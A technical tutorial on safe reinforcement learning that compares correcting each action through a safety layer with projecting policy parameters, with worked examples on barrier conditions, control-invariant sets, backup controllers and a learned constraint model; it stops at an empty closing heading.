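# Projecting actions or projecting policy parameters to keep safety limits at every step in reinforcement learning

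## Two places to enforce a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the outcome and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. The score alone does not keep the agent safe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that scores higher by driving faster and so runs a higher risk of collision. Safe reinforcement learning adds explicit limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance.

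To enforce such a limit, an engineer can add a safety layer that corrects each action just before the agent carries it out, or have the training algorithm correct the agent's decision rule each time training changes it. Both corrections can be projections, which replace an unacceptable action or decision rule with the nearest acceptable one. Which correction suits a task depends largely on whether the limit applies to every step or to an average.

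### States, actions, reward and cost

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes the environment's state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning suits problems that have an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it.

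A warehouse robot drives in a straight line towards a shelf. Its state $s_t$ is the distance left in metres. Its action $a_t$ is the speed, in metres per second, that it holds for the next tenth of a second, so $s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.1\,a_t$. The reward is $-s_t$, which favours arriving early, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The warehouse has a speed limit of 2 m/s. A second signal, the cost $c_t$, represents this limit and is 1 on each step above it and 0 otherwise.

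A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The policy parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that determine this rule. The robot's policy has one parameter and proposes the speed $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta s$, which is high when the robot is far away and falls as it approaches. In most current work, the policy is a neural network and $\theta$ contains all its weights. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 88 inputs and two outputs, such a network has 9,986 parameters.

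Training alternates between running episodes with the current $\theta$ and changing $\theta$ in a direction that should raise the reward. Most algorithms also estimate a value function, the reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over everything random in the environment and the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A critic is a learned approximation of the value function, often a second neural network. A cost critic is a learned approximation of future cost.

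### A limit on the average and a limit on every step

The standard model of this setting without costs is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a budget $d$:

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d$$

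Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The condition on $J_c$ is an expected-cost constraint, which suits quantities that add up over time, such as wear on a machine. Many papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the budget no longer corresponds to a plain count of violations. A reported cost is comparable to a budget only if both use the same convention.

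A state-wise constraint applies at every time step. In the version that Zhao and colleagues give in their survey, a policy is acceptable only if

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ of every trajectory that } \pi_\theta \text{ can produce.}$$

For the warehouse robot, $w = 0$, so $a_t \le 2$ must hold at all times. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists limits of this type on the torque in a robot's joints, the distance between a car and its surroundings, and the altitude of a drone in a restricted corridor. Exceeding a torque limit even once can permanently damage the hardware, even if the average over many episodes is low.

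### Projecting an action, or projecting θ

The projection of a point $z$ onto a set $K$ is the point of $K$ that lies closest to $z$:

$$\mathrm{proj}_K(z) = \arg\min_{y \in K} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - z \rVert^2$$

Projection leaves a point already in $K$ unchanged. If $K$ is closed, non-empty and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), every point has exactly one nearest point in $K$. In one dimension, projecting onto an interval moves any number outside it to the nearest endpoint.

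Action projection applies this to what the robot is about to do. Let $A(s)$ be the safe action set, the actions that keep the constraint in state $s$. The safety layer receives the proposal $\pi_\theta(s_t)$ and executes

$$a_t = \mathrm{proj}_{A(s_t)}\big(\pi_\theta(s_t)\big).$$

Suppose $\theta = 0.6$. At 6 m from the shelf, the policy outputs 3.6 m/s, and the safety layer reduces this to 2 m/s. At 3 m, the policy outputs 1.8 m/s, which the layer leaves unchanged. Because the limit applies to the speed command itself, the safe action set is the same everywhere. If the limit were on the distance to a wall, the set would shrink as the robot approached the wall. The layer would need a constraint model, a function that predicts how an action will change the distance.

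Parameter projection applies the same operation to $\theta$, once per training update. Let $\Theta$ be the set of acceptable parameters and $\Delta_k$ the change that the training algorithm wants to make:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\Theta}(\theta_k + \Delta_k)$$

If the robot never starts more than 6 m away, the speed limit holds at every step exactly when $6\theta \le 2$, so $\Theta$ contains the values from 0 to 1/3. If an update raises $\theta$ to 0.6, projection lowers it to 1/3. The robot now starts at 2 m/s from 6 m, as it did with the safety layer. From 3 m, it starts at only 1 m/s, although the unprojected speed of 1.8 m/s was within the limit. A single parameter governs the speed in every state, so lowering it to make one state safe slows the robot in all of them. A network with thousands of parameters has more freedom to change the action in one state without changing it in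 another, but an engineer cannot determine its safe set by inspecting the weights, as one can for $\theta s$.

The safety layer has to run for as long as the robot operates. Parameter projection happens only during training, and the finished policy runs without correction. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of each kind. SafeLayer projects actions using a linear constraint model. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes a step within a trust region, the neighbourhood of the current policy that one update cannot leave, and then projects the result onto the constraint set.

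### How a policy can meet its budget and be unsafe half the time

Methods such as PCPO project onto a set that an expected-cost constraint defines, and this changes what the projection achieves. Suppose that half of the robot's episodes start 6 m from the shelf and half start 3 m from it, and that the engineer allows a budget of 5 violations per episode on average. The policy has $\theta = 0.6$ and no safety layer. From 6 m its speeds are 3.6, 3.38, 3.18 m/s and so on, each 6% lower than the last, and they stay above 2 m/s for exactly 10 steps. From 3 m the robot starts at 1.8 m/s and never breaks the limit. The expected cost is

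$$J_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 5.$$

The policy meets its budget, so parameter projection leaves $\theta$ at 0.6. Half of the episodes are still unsafe, with speeds up to 1.8 times the limit.

The set of parameters that meet the budget also has a gap in it, so it is not convex. At $\theta = 0.7$ the average rises to 6 violations, which is too many, but at $\theta = 4$ it falls to 4.5, back within the budget. At $\theta = 4$ the robot sets off from 6 m at 24 m/s and covers most of the distance in so few steps that it has little time to accumulate cost, since the cost counts the steps that exceed the limit and ignores by how much. Practical algorithms avoid searching the whole set and instead use an approximation of $J_c$ near the current $\theta$.

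Trained policies show the same gap between average cost and the cost of a single episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. One was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which searches a trust region for the best policy that meets a limit on expected cost. On PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, CPO averaged a cost of 19 per episode, but its costliest 10% of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. Its total reward was 2.9, against about 25 for three algorithms that exceeded the budget, so it was not giving up safety in exchange for performance.

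Tightening the constraint failed on PointGoal1. As Tetteh and Fleming penalized cost more strongly, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. On two simulated locomotion tasks, lower budgets during training brought the worst episodes within the original budget without a collapse in reward. They attribute the difference to safe episodes with a high reward being common in locomotion but rare among the hazards of the navigation tasks.

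### The exception: a budget of zero

The two constraints are equivalent when the budget is exactly zero and the cost is positive on every step that breaks the limit and zero on every other step. Any violation with a probability above zero then makes the average cost positive, so a policy with $J_c = 0$ keeps the limit at every step, apart from events of probability zero. For the warehouse robot, both constraints then allow exactly the values of $\theta$ up to 1/3. The argument needs non-negative costs, because a negative cost on safe steps could cancel out a violation.

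An algorithm still has to find such a policy, and results are mixed. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) gave a zero budget to CPO and to PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the cost exceeds the budget. Neither reached zero violations, even after training converged. One cause they examined is that the cost stays at zero until a violation happens. When they made it positive on every step that took the robot closer to a hazard, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned less reward. An automated search for better cost functions then produced policies with zero violations and comparable reward in all their test environments.

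Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero for ten existing algorithms. On Hopper Velocity, a task with a speed limit, CPO completed every episode without a violation. On the harder Point Goal task, 86% of its episodes were free of violations, and its average reward was negative. Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, earned a positive reward on Point Goal, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. They attribute the remaining gap partly to rare cost signals and to noise in estimates from limited data. For example, if a policy breaks the limit in one episode in 1,000, a batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no violation for the algorithm to correct. Wagner and colleagues recommend pairing their method with safeguards that operate after deployment.

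### Three strengths of guarantee

The word "safe" can stand for claims of very different strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels. The lowest covers limits on an average, along with penalties that merely discourage violations. Above it come limits that hold with a stated probability, and at the top limits that always hold. The robot with $\theta = 0.6$ and no safety layer fares as follows:

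| Claim | Condition | Robot with θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on average | The expected number of violations per episode is at most d | Holds for d = 5 |
| Safe with high probability | The chance of any violation in an episode is at most δ | Fails for every δ below 0.5 |
| Safe at every step | No step of any episode breaks the limit | Fails |

A probability means little until one knows what it refers to. The formula that Brunke and colleagues give for the middle level applies to each step separately. If each step is safe with a probability of 99% and the steps are independent, only 37% of 100-step episodes pass without a violation. The condition in the table covers the whole episode and is much stricter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it a joint chance constraint and show how an expected-cost constraint can enforce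 it:

$$P(\text{any violation in the episode}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}]$$

If the budget is 0.05 violations per episode, at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. A budget of 5 gives only an upper bound of 5 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. An expected-cost constraint therefore usefully limits the chance of a violation in an individual episode only if the budget is well below one violation.

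"High probability" can also refer to the learning process. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm keeps expected cost within a limit with high probability over the randomness of learning. The agent is thus very likely to be safe on average, but individual episodes may still break the limit. "State-wise" also has two meanings. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao and colleagues bound the expected cost at each step, whereas the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same lead author, bounds the cost itself.

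### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies with parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_n$, and the agent usually acts with each of them to collect data. Safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to meet the constraint, while safety after convergence requires this only of the last one. The difference matters little in a simulator, but on a physical machine an early mistake can break the hardware or injure someone.

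When a safety guarantee applies and how strong it is can vary independently. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues covers every policy used in training, but only on average. The policies that He and colleagues obtained with their improved cost functions had no violations in testing, though this was true only after training had converged.

Action projection is the more direct route to safety during training because the safety layer works from the first step, however poor $\theta$ still is, but the layer must already know the safe action set. Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on policy optimization that a hard state-wise guarantee during training is impossible without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a guarantee for a filter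 that replaces unsafe actions, provided that an acceptable fallback action exists in every state the agent meets and that the estimate of each action's cost is accurate. In simulated driving, the filter cut the average collision rate of an already trained policy from 0.0822 to 0.0069, though the cost it checked was closeness to other vehicles, which is only a proxy for collisions.

Parameter projection can also enforce a safety limit during training. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes methods that define a set of safe policies in advance and move the policy back into the set whenever it leaves. Defining the set requires considerable knowledge of the environment, and the set limits what the agent can explore. A model-free method for an expected-cost constraint requires less knowledge, but it has to estimate $J_c$ from episodes the agent has already run, including unsafe ones. Wagner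 and colleagues accept this and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. That assumption does not hold for a robot that learns in a warehouse where people are working.

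## Choosing a limit that the next action can keep

A safety layer needs a test that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The test was simple for the warehouse robot because the limit applied to the speed command itself. Many limits instead apply to a quantity, such as position, that an action changes only with a delay. An action can then satisfy the limit at the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable.

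### Why checking the next position fails

A cart moves along a track and must never pass position 10. Its state $s = (p, v)$ consists of its position and velocity, and its action $a$ is an acceleration between −1 and 1. With a prime marking the value at the next step, the cart moves as follows:

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

Suppose the cart is at $p = 6$ with $v = 3$. Its next position is 9 whatever action it takes, so every action passes a check that the next position is within the limit of 10. But its velocity is then at least 2, which takes it to 11 or beyond on the following step. If the cart instead starts at $p = 4$ with the same velocity, full braking ($a = -1$ at every step) takes it through 7 and 9 to 10, where it stops. Any weaker braking on the first step would take it past the limit.

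The next position, $p + v$, does not depend on $a$. A layer that checks only this position cannot help by changing the action, since either all actions pass or all fail. Control engineers say such a limit has a relative degree above one. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is common in robots with position or altitude limits, because their controls often affect acceleration rather than position.

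Checking the position two steps ahead makes the test depend on $a$, since $p'' = p + 2v + a$, but this only postpones the failure. From $p = 3$ and $v = 4$, full braking gives positions 7 and 10, which both pass. The cart still has a velocity of 2, so it reaches 12 on the next step and breaks the limit.

### Keeping the next state in a control-invariant set

The layer should test whether the cart can still stop in time. Under full braking, a cart with velocity $v > 0$ travels a further $D(v) = v + (v-1) + (v-2) + \dots$, where the sum ends at the last positive term. For $v \le 0$, set $D(v) = 0$. The states from which the cart can stop in time are

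$$C = \{(p, v) : p + D(v) \le 10\}.$$

Since $D(3) = 6$, the state $(4, 3)$ lies exactly on the boundary of $C$ and $(6, 3)$ lies outside it.

$C$ is a control-invariant set, which means that from every state in $C$, some action keeps the system in $C$. If $v > 0$, full braking moves the cart forward by $v$ and shortens the remaining braking distance by the same amount, so $p + D(v)$ does not change. If $v \le 0$, full braking keeps the cart from moving forward.

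The safe action set $A(s)$ now contains every permitted action whose next state lies in $C$. This matches the definition in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), where an action is safe if some policy can keep the constraint at all later steps.

Suppose that the cart starts in $C$ and that the layer executes only actions from $A(s_t)$. A proof by induction shows that the limit then holds at every step:

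- The initial state $s_0$ is in $C$ by assumption.
- If $s_t$ is in $C$, then $A(s_t)$ contains at least one action, because $C$ is control-invariant. The layer executes an action from $A(s_t)$, so $s_{t+1}$ is also in $C$.

Every state of the episode is therefore in $C$. Since $D(v)$ is never negative, every state in $C$ has $p \le 10$.

The proof holds for any policy parameters $\theta$, provided that the equations of motion are exact and the cart carries out the action it receives.

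Suppose the policy proposes $a = 1$ at $p = 2$ and $v = 3$. The next position is 5, which leaves 5 units for braking. For a velocity $v'$ between 2 and 3, the braking distance is $3v' - 3$, so $v'$ can be at most 8/3. The safe actions run from −1 to −1/3, and the projection replaces 1 with −1/3.

The choice of set determines how much freedom the policy keeps. The set of states with $p \le 10$ and $v \le 0$ is also control-invariant, by the same proof, but a cart kept in this set could never move forward. $C$ is the largest such set, because no other way of driving stops the cart sooner.

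For other systems, an engineer can compute the largest set numerically on a grid of states. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, while a drone with ten state variables needs $10^{20}$.

### Barrier conditions

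A barrier condition expresses the same requirement as an inequality. Let $h(s) = 10 - p - D(v)$, the distance that would remain after full braking, so that $C$ contains exactly the states with $h(s) \ge 0$. The discrete-time barrier condition is

$$h(s') \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Applying it $t$ times gives $h(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t h(s_0)$, so $h$ never becomes negative if the cart starts in $C$. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023) describes this as $h$ decaying no faster than a geometric sequence.

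With $\alpha = 1$, the condition requires only that the next state be in $C$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the cart approach the limit more gradually. At $p = 0$ and $v = 2$, where $h = 7$, the choice of $\alpha$ has the following effect:

| α | Smallest allowed h at the next step | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All, from −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | −1 to −0.3 |

An engineer can write this inequality for any function $h$, but it guarantees safety only if every state with $h(s) \ge 0$ has a permitted action that satisfies it. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) includes this requirement in its definition of a control barrier function.

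The obvious candidate for the cart, $h(s) = 10 - p$, fails the requirement. Its barrier condition reduces to $v \le \alpha(10 - p)$, which does not contain the action $a$. At $p = 6$ and $v = 5$, $h$ is positive, but every action takes the cart to position 11. A safety layer based on a barrier function therefore needs evidence that a suitable action always exists within the actuator limits.

Barrier conditions are popular partly because enforcing them can take little computation. If the dynamics are control-affine (for a fixed state, the next state is a linear function of the action plus a constant) and $h$ is linear, the condition is a linear inequality in $a$. Finding the nearest safe action is then a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Cheng and colleagues use only linear $h$, and *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics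 Approximation* (2026) gives control-affine dynamics as the condition for solving the problem efficiently.

### Backup controllers

We can write a formula for $D(v)$ because we know that full braking is the best response. Few real machines have such a simple formula, but an engineer can often design a backup controller that brings the machine to safety, and then simulate it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for this controller. It must keep the system inside a small terminal set that satisfies the limit, and from the states around this set it must bring the system into the set within a fixed time without breaking the limit on the way. The states from which it succeeds form a control-invariant set. The layer needs no formula for this set, because it can check whether a state belongs to the set by simulating the backup controller from that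 state.

For the cart, the terminal set can be $p \le 10$ and $v \le 0$, with full braking as the backup. A three-step simulation certifies only velocities up to 3, since a faster cart is still moving when the simulation ends. A weaker backup also shrinks the set of certified states. At half strength, the cart travels 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5 units while braking from $v = 3$, so it would have to start braking by $p = -0.5$ instead of $p = 4$. The guarantee would still hold, but the layer would intervene much earlier.

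Kim and colleagues compare three filters that use a backup in different ways:

- A backup control barrier function applies barrier conditions along the simulated backup trajectory and projects the proposed action onto the actions that satisfy them.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for one control interval, followed by the backup. If this trajectory is unsafe, the filter executes the backup action.
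- gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup. It leaves the policy in control if at least one later switch gives a safe trajectory.

At $p = 2$ and $v = 3$, with a proposal of 1, model predictive shielding would brake at −1, whereas projection onto $A(s)$ brakes at only −1/3. But projection is not always less intrusive. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it, and the robot could hide in a side pocket. With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then reached the goal.

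Averaged over five trials, gatekeeper left the policy's action unchanged on 87.5% of steps, shielding on 55.3% and the barrier function on 28.8%. To achieve its rate, gatekeeper predicted the policy's behaviour up to ten seconds ahead. All three filters depend on an accurate model.

### Disturbances with a known bound

The cart's equations leave out forces such as a slope or a gust of wind. Suppose that $v' = v + a + w$, where the disturbance $w$ is unknown but stays between −0.5 and 0.5. In the worst case, full braking slows the cart by only 0.5 per step, so the cart needs 10.5 units to stop from $v = 3$, the same as with half-strength braking and no disturbance.

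In each state of a robust control-invariant set, some action keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance within the bound. The layer admits only such actions, so the induction proof still holds. Markgraf and colleagues use sets of this kind in their experiments. A barrier condition can account for disturbances through a safety margin that tightens its inequality.

The disturbance must also be small enough for the actuators to counteract. If $w$ could exceed 1, it could overpower the cart's brakes, and no robust control-invariant set would exist. An error in a learned constraint model can be treated as a disturbance only if it can be bounded.

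### PS2-RL: learning the backup controller

The system that Yun and colleagues built, PS2-RL, uses a backup control barrier function and obtains the backup by reinforcement learning. They construct the layer in three stages:

1. They choose an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering one metre below a ceiling. Around it they compute a simple feedback controller and a small ellipsoid of states that the controller provably never leaves. This ellipsoid is the terminal set.
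2. They train a policy to reach the ellipsoid. An episode that arrives after $N$ steps without breaking the limit scores $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1, and any other episode scores 0. The training thus favours safe arrival first and speed second.
3. They freeze this policy as the backup. At every control step, the layer simulates it for one or two seconds from the current state and calculates how the current action would shift the simulated trajectory. This gives a list of linear inequalities, and a quadratic program finds the nearest action that satisfies them all.

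Nobody has to verify the learned backup network, because a state counts as safe only if the network recovers from it in simulation. A poorly trained backup therefore shrinks the set of states that count as safe without making the layer less safe.

The guarantee holds for any task policy, trained or not, but it requires a known, deterministic, control-affine model of the dynamics. The system must also start in the certified set, and the layer must act often enough to cover the motion between control steps. Yun and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the equations with a differentiable simulator, although the inequalities would then be approximate.

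The two simulated tests of PS2-RL use reference paths designed to break the safety limit. In the first, a vehicle's reference path swings 2.5 m to each side in a lane that allows only 1.8 m. In the second, the reference path for a quadrotor with ten state variables is a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, above a 3 m ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The errors below measure the distance from the reference path, so no safe policy can reduce them to zero.

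| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL, explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| CPO, budget of zero | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

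The first two rows differ only in the backup. On the loop, the learned backup recovered from 84% of the test states and the hand-designed one from 60%. Just below the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%, so the learned backup let the quadrotor fly closer to the limit. In a separate lane-keeping study with a three-second backup, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest control-invariant set at 5 m/s.

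Relative degree explains much of CBF-RL's large error on the loop. CBF-RL's barrier condition for the quadrotor included only thrust, because rotation commands affect altitude even less directly than thrust does, so its filter could not use rotation to avoid the ceiling. Yun and colleagues tentatively attribute the violations under shielding to rapid switching between the policy and the backup.

They also removed the layer from one trained quadrotor policy, which then broke through the ceiling in every episode because it had learned to rely on the correction. Adding the layer to a policy trained without any limit made all episodes safe, but that policy's velocity error was 1.12 m/s, compared with 0.63 m/s for the policy trained with the layer.

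The layer took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on the quadrotor, well within the 20 milliseconds between control steps. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds, and all episodes remained safe. The simulated machines obeyed the same equations that the layer used, so these results confirm that the method works when the model is right but do not measure the effect of model errors.

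### When no action is safe

Inside a control-invariant set, there is always at least one safe action. There may be none if the system starts outside the invariant set, if a disturbance exceeds its bound, or if several constraints conflict. *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the example of a neighbouring car swerving into the controlled car's lane. Projection onto an empty set is undefined, so the designer has to decide in advance what the layer should do in that case.

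Checking the initial state can prevent some cases where the backup cannot recover. Yun and colleagues accept an initial state only after a simulation shows that the backup can recover from it. For the cart, the same test would reject a start at $p = 6$ and $v = 3$.

If the cart is already in that state, the layer should choose the action that leads to the smallest peak violation. Full braking takes the cart through 9 and 11 to a stop at 12. A layer that minimizes only the violation at the next step would allow a proposal of $a = 1$, because the next position, 9, is within the limit. The cart would then reach 19 even with full braking from that point on.

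*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a learned filter. The goal is to maximize reward within the limit where the limit can be kept, and to minimize peak harm elsewhere. One network estimates the lowest peak harm still achievable after each action, and another uses this estimate to correct the actions the policy proposes.

On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, the filter reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward earned without it. When a strong push made it impossible to stay both upright and clear of a person, the robot fell away from the person. The method needs no model of the dynamics, but Zhang and colleagues state that its learned estimate is not a formal certificate.

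A layer that solves an optimization problem can instead use a slack variable $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which relaxes the barrier condition:

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s) - \varepsilon$$

The layer then minimizes the size of its correction plus $K\varepsilon$. Cheng and colleagues suggest a very large $K$, such as $10^{12}$, so that the layer uses slack only when necessary. The limits on the action itself stay strict because they reflect what the motors can physically do.

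Cheng and colleagues also prove a bound on how far $h$ can fall below zero. If the slack never exceeds $\varepsilon$ anywhere in the enlarged set $h(s) \ge -\varepsilon/\alpha$, the system stays in that set. For the cart at $p = 6$ and $v = 3$, $h = -2$, and full braking keeps $h$ at that value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition requires $h(s') \ge -1$, so the cart needs a slack of 1. The bound is then $h \ge -2$, which matches the stop at 12.

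*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) warns that if the penalty weights are badly tuned, a layer of this kind may allow large violations to improve task performance.

A simpler fallback is to stop commanding motion. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) does this when its search finds no admissible correction. This suits a machine that halts without a command, but the cart would keep its velocity of 3 and pass the limit.

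Whichever fallback the designer chooses, the layer still outputs an action when no safe one exists. It should record these steps separately from ordinary corrections because the guarantee does not cover them.

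## Building a layer that corrects each action

The safety layers described so far work from known equations of motion. Engineers often lack reliable equations but have records of how a machine has behaved. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learn the constraint model from such records and choose its form so that the projection needs only a few arithmetic operations. When an action breaks several limits at once, this calculation can return an unsafe action, so the layer needs a numerical solver instead.

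### Fitting the constraint model

Let $c(s)$ be a measured quantity in state $s$, such as a temperature in a data centre or the torque on a robot's joint, and let $c_{\max}$ be its limit. Dalal and colleagues build the constraint model before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The agent starts each episode in a random place and takes random actions. Every step adds a record $(s, a, s')$ to the data. An episode ends when time runs out or when the agent breaks a limit.
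2. A small neural network takes the state and outputs a vector $g(s)$ with one number for each component of the action. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared error of the prediction

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

3. The finished network goes into the safety layer. Dalal and colleagues also tried training it further during reinforcement learning, but this brought no benefit.

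Each component of $g(s)$ estimates how much the quantity rises per unit of the corresponding action component. The estimate can depend on the state in a complicated way, but for a fixed state the prediction is linear in the action, which makes the projection simple. Each limit has its own network, and a single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough in all of the paper's experiments.

When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied data matters more than a low error on held-out records.

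Random actions also break limits, so collecting data with them is not safe. One suggestion for a physical machine is to use logs from its existing controller instead. The logs need only contain states and actions, and nobody has to know how the controller chose the actions.

The model has no term for changes that happen without any action. When $a = 0$, it predicts $c(s') = c(s)$, but the cart on its track moves forward by $v$ whatever the action is. An engineer can add a second network output $f(s)$ to model this drift. The derivation below still applies, with $c(s) + f(s)$ in place of $c(s)$.

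### Deriving the correction

Write $\hat a$ for the action that the policy proposes. The layer looks for the nearest action whose predicted outcome is within the limit:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12 \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le c_{\max}$$

This is a quadratic program. To solve it, attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the limit and form the Lagrangian

$$L(a, \lambda) = \tfrac12 \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(c(s) + g(s)^\top a - c_{\max}\big).$$

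The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify the solution $a^*$. Besides $\lambda \ge 0$ and the limit itself, they require

$$a^* - \hat a + \lambda g(s) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\,\big(c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* - c_{\max}\big) = 0.$$

The equation on the left gives $a^* = \hat a - \lambda g(s)$, so any correction points directly against $g(s)$. The equation on the right leaves two cases. If $\lambda = 0$, the layer returns the proposal unchanged, which is correct when the proposal already meets the limit. If $\lambda > 0$, the predicted quantity must land exactly on the limit. Substituting $a^*$ into $c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* = c_{\max}$ and solving for $\lambda$ covers both cases in one formula:

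$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \hat a - c_{\max}}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = \hat a - \lambda\, g(s)$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit.

Suppose an agent saves electricity by slowing two fans in a server room. The temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $c = 0.85$, and the limit is 0.90. The network outputs $g = (0.10, 0.05)$, so slowing the first fan heats the room twice as much as slowing the second. The policy proposes $\hat a = (0.8, 0.4)$. The layer computes:

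- predicted temperature: $0.85 + 0.10 \cdot 0.8 + 0.05 \cdot 0.4 = 0.95$, which is 0.05 too high
- multiplier: $\lambda = 0.05 / (0.10^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.05 / 0.0125 = 4$
- corrected action: $(0.8, 0.4) - 4 \cdot (0.10, 0.05) = (0.4, 0.2)$
- new prediction: $0.85 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.90$

The layer halves both components here only because the proposal is parallel to $g$. A proposal of $(0.9, 0.2)$ also gives a prediction of 0.95 and $\lambda = 4$, but the corrected action is $(0.5, 0)$. Halving that proposal would also meet the limit, but it would move the action slightly farther from the proposal (0.46 instead of 0.45).

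The multiplier $\lambda$ also shows when the layer intervenes, since it is positive exactly then. In their videos, Dalal and colleagues coloured the simulated object a deeper red as $\lambda$ grew. The red appeared less often as training went on, because the policy learned to steer away from the walls without correction.

The formula fails if $g(s) = 0$, because no action then changes the prediction. If the prediction is also above the limit, the layer needs one of the fallbacks for an empty safe action set. If $g(s)$ is very small, the correction can be larger than the motors can deliver, because shrinking $g$ tenfold makes the correction for the same excess ten times as large.

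### Results on four small tasks

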